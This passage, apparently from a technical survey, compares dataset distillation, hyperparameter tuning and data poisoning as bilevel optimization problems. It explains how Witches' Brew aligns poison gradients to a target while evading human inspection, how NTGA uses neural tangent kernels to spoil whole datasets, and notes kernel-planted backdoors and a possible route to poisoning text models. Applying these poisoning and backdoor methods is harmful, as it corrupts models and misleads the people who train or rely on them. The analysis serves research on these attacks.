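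*Enabling On-Device Learning via Experience Replay with Efficient Dataset Condensation* (2024) explains that the aim is to reproduce the training trajectory of the original data. Two runs that start from the same parameters and have the same gradient at every step follow the same trajectory to the same model. The distiller therefore needs only the derivative of one training gradient with respect to the synthetic data, with θₜ held fixed, and doesn't have to trace the data's effect through later steps.

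In the regression example, a single point can match the gradient of the clean data perfectly. The two clean points have a combined gradient of 5(θ − 1), and the point (√5, √5) has the same gradient at every slope θ, so training on it takes exactly the same path. Matching the gradient at only one slope is much weaker. At θ = 0, the point (1, 5) has the correct gradient of −5, but training on it ends at a slope of 5 rather than 1.

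For networks, a small synthetic set is unlikely to match everywhere, so the method is an approximation. Matching the average features of real and synthetic images takes less computation. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) conjectures that gradient matching does better because it effectively compares local features and gives more weight to those that affect the loss.

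### Gradient matching as an attack

*Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching to make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attacker makes small changes to training images that already carry the label the attacker wants the network to predict, so that their training gradient resembles the gradient of the chosen image with that label. Adding the chosen image itself to the training set with the wrong label would be easiest, but a person checking the data might notice.

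With g_target for the target's gradient and g_poison for the sum of the poisoned images' gradients, the attack is

minimize 1 − (g_target · g_poison)/(‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖).

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so only their directions matter. The attacker computes both gradients at the fixed parameters of a network trained on clean data. Each step uses only the poisoned images and the target, without the rest of the training set or any retraining. The full attack runs 250 steps from each of eight random starting perturbations and keeps the result with the best alignment.

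To see why alignment can replace the bilevel problem, let A be the loss on the mislabelled target and J the victim's training loss. If the gradient of A changes at a rate of at most K, a training step of size α lowers A whenever

αK < 2 cos φ · ‖∇A‖/‖∇J‖,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they stay aligned and the steps stay small enough, ordinary training keeps lowering the attacker's loss as well. (The proposition printed in the paper has the ratio of gradient lengths upside down, which would allow steps that overshoot.)

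The weak point is the assumption that the gradients stay aligned, because the attacker aligns them at one set of parameters and the victim passes through many others. Suppose the attacker wants the regression model to predict −2 at x = 2. The gradient of that loss is 4(θ + 1), and the gradient for the poisoned point (1, 0.5) is θ − 0.5. Both are positive at the clean slope of 1, so they appear perfectly aligned. But once the slope falls below 0.5, the poisoned point pulls it back up, away from the −1 the attacker needs.

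In a test on ResNet-18, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout training on the poisoned data but became negative on clean data. This supports the explanation, although the proposition does not guarantee it. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. It could poison ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours, while MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days by the paper's estimate.

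These results are strong, but they depend on changing the prediction for one image. The indiscriminate version that Lu and colleagues tested did less damage than Gradient Canceling.

### Replacing training with a kernel

Another shortcut uses a learner whose training has a closed-form solution. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and kernel regression predicts an answer by combining the training answers according to these similarities. For a network f, the neural tangent kernel is

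k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

with gradients taken with respect to the parameters. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same change in the parameters affects both predictions. As the network's width grows towards infinity, the kernel stops changing during training, and training with squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression.

Kernel-based distillation solves for the predictions directly. If the synthetic points S have answers y_S, kernel ridge regression predicts

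K_RS(K_SS + λI)⁻¹y_S

on the original inputs R. The matrix K_RS contains the similarities between original and synthetic points, and K_SS those among the synthetic points. The distiller adjusts S to bring these predictions close to the original answers, with no training run to differentiate through. *Loss-Curvature Matching for Dataset Selection and Condensation* (2023) describes the result as a summary of the dataset for the kernel.

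Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, reverse the objective. Their attack (NTGA) alters the training images but not the labels, and maximizes the validation loss of the predictions

K_VD K_DD⁻¹(I − exp(−ηK_DD t))Y.

V is the validation data, D is the altered training data, Y is its labels, and t is how long the network has trained. In the regression example, k(x, x′) is xx′ and the formula is exact. If training is continuous and the slope starts at zero, the slope at time t is 1 − e⁻⁵ᵗ on the clean points and (1 − e⁻⁹ᵗ)/9 after adding (2, −2). The attacker can differentiate these expressions at any t without running the training steps that lead up to it.

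The kernel matrix has one row and one column for each training point, so it would have about 1.8 billion entries for the 42,500 CIFAR-10 images in Yuan and Wu's experiments. They therefore divide the data into blocks (4,000 images each for CIFAR-10) and attack each block separately. The table shows the test accuracy of a small convolutional network trained on the altered images. Deep Confuse is an earlier attack that trains a second network to alter the images.

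| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 78.1% | 96.0% |
| Deep Confuse | 46.2% | 44.8% | 93.0% |
| NTGA, t = 1 | 23.9% | 41.2% | 79.0% |
| NTGA, t = 64 | 15.6% | 42.3% | 77.0% |
| NTGA, t = 4,096 | 21.3% | 48.2% | 88.2% |
| NTGA, fully trained | 30.9% | 65.6% | 89.6% |

NTGA was weakest on all three datasets when it targeted the fully trained kernel. The victims stopped training early to avoid overfitting, so the attacker did better by assuming a shorter run. Poison made with a fully connected kernel also transferred to the convolutional network on MNIST, lowering its accuracy to 26% at t = 64.

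NTGA changed every training image, so these results are relevant to a data owner who wants to make a published dataset useless for training. They do not show what an attacker who controls a few per cent of the data could do. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that several newer attacks protect data better than NTGA. The kernel also only approximates the victim network. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022), which uses a kernel to plant backdoors, warns that poison designed this way may not carry over to real network training.

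### One solver for several tasks

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to select training data as well as to poison it. For selection, they optimize the number of times each example appears. These counts must be whole numbers, so the method computes the metagradient with respect to a small extra weight given to every example at one training step. Then, for each example in a random subset, it adds a copy if the metagradient indicates that doing so would lower the loss, and removes one if adding a copy would raise the loss.

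On the small version of DataComp, a benchmark that fixes the training procedure and compares only the choice of data, this method improved on the previous best by about as much as the previous best improved on random data. The method also selected examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 36.7%, compared with 35.2% for both the full data and an earlier selection method, LESS. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 42.5% with this method, 41.2% with the full data and 41.8% with LESS. The gains are modest, and the selection showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples.

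The third use was tuning the learning rate at each stage of training, which implicit methods cannot do. In the regression example, training to the minimum gives a slope of 1 at any learning rate η for which training converges, so the implicit derivative with respect to η is zero. After three training steps from a slope of zero, the slope is 1 − (1 − 5η)³, and its derivative at η = 0.1 is 3.75.

Fifty metagradient steps turned a constant learning rate into a schedule for CIFAR-10 that matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. However, metagradient steps must run in sequence, while the grid search can run in parallel. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using metagradients to tune a few well-studied settings. The experiment is better evidence that the solver can handle different kinds of problems than that it is a practical way to tune learning rates.

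In 2026, Liao and colleagues used KFAC hypergradients both for poisoning and for weighting training data, including image datasets in which some classes are rare. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class ten times the size of the smallest, KFAC gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for one-step unrolling and 86.1% without weighting. On CIFAR-100, KFAC beat SAMA, a solver that ignores curvature, by 1.1 points at the mildest imbalance but trailed it by 0.2 points at the most severe, although the paper describes the 1.1-point gain as occurring under severe imbalance.

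Other recent work extends metagradients to larger data problems. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) divides training into segments instead of differentiating through the full run. It also learns a rule for weighting examples that can be applied to data collected later. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses the metagradient of each example's weight as a reward for training a text generator. This avoids changing text in small steps, so it may offer a way around the discrete-token problem in poisoning. The method worked when the metagradient was computed through Adam but failed with plain gradient descent, even if the model was later trained with Adam.

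### Where the analogy fails

Data poisoning can involve far more variables than hyperparameter tuning. A penalty weight is one number, and trying a few dozen values is often enough. Poisoning 1,000 CIFAR-10 images means choosing more than three million pixel values, so the attacker depends on gradients and has no practical way to check whether a much better attack exists.

Distilled images can look like noise because only the learner uses them. Poisoned data must be valid input, and often must also pass a filter or a human check. These constraints can greatly weaken an attack, as clipping did with Gradient Canceling.

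A tuner usually trains the final model, and a distiller can publish a recommended learning rate along with the images, but a poisoner has to expect a victim who trains differently. In *Witches' Brew*, poison made without data augmentation succeeded every time against a victim who used none, but only 32.5% of the time against one who randomly shifted and flipped the images. Applying the same shifts and flips while making the poison raised the success rate to 91%. A different architecture is harder to allow for. In a separate benchmark, poison made on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18 but only 8% against VGG11. Making the poison on six networks of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

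If several models fit the training data equally well, a hyperparameter tuner can keep the one with the lowest validation loss. A poisoning attacker doesn't control the victim's training, so an attacker who finds a damaging model through warm starts cannot make the victim choose it.

Finally, tuning usually lowers the validation loss, as training does, while poisoning raises it. A rough hypergradient may be good enough when both levels favor a model that predicts well. In the class-imbalance tests, switching between three solvers changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. When Liao and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image to make the data useless, accuracy was 23% with KFAC, 57% with conjugate gradients and 75% with stocBiO, another implicit method. The two tests used different sets of solvers and very different numbers of variables, so the conflict between the levels may explain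 only part of the difference. Still, a solver's good results on tuning or data selection are weak evidence that it will find a strong attack.
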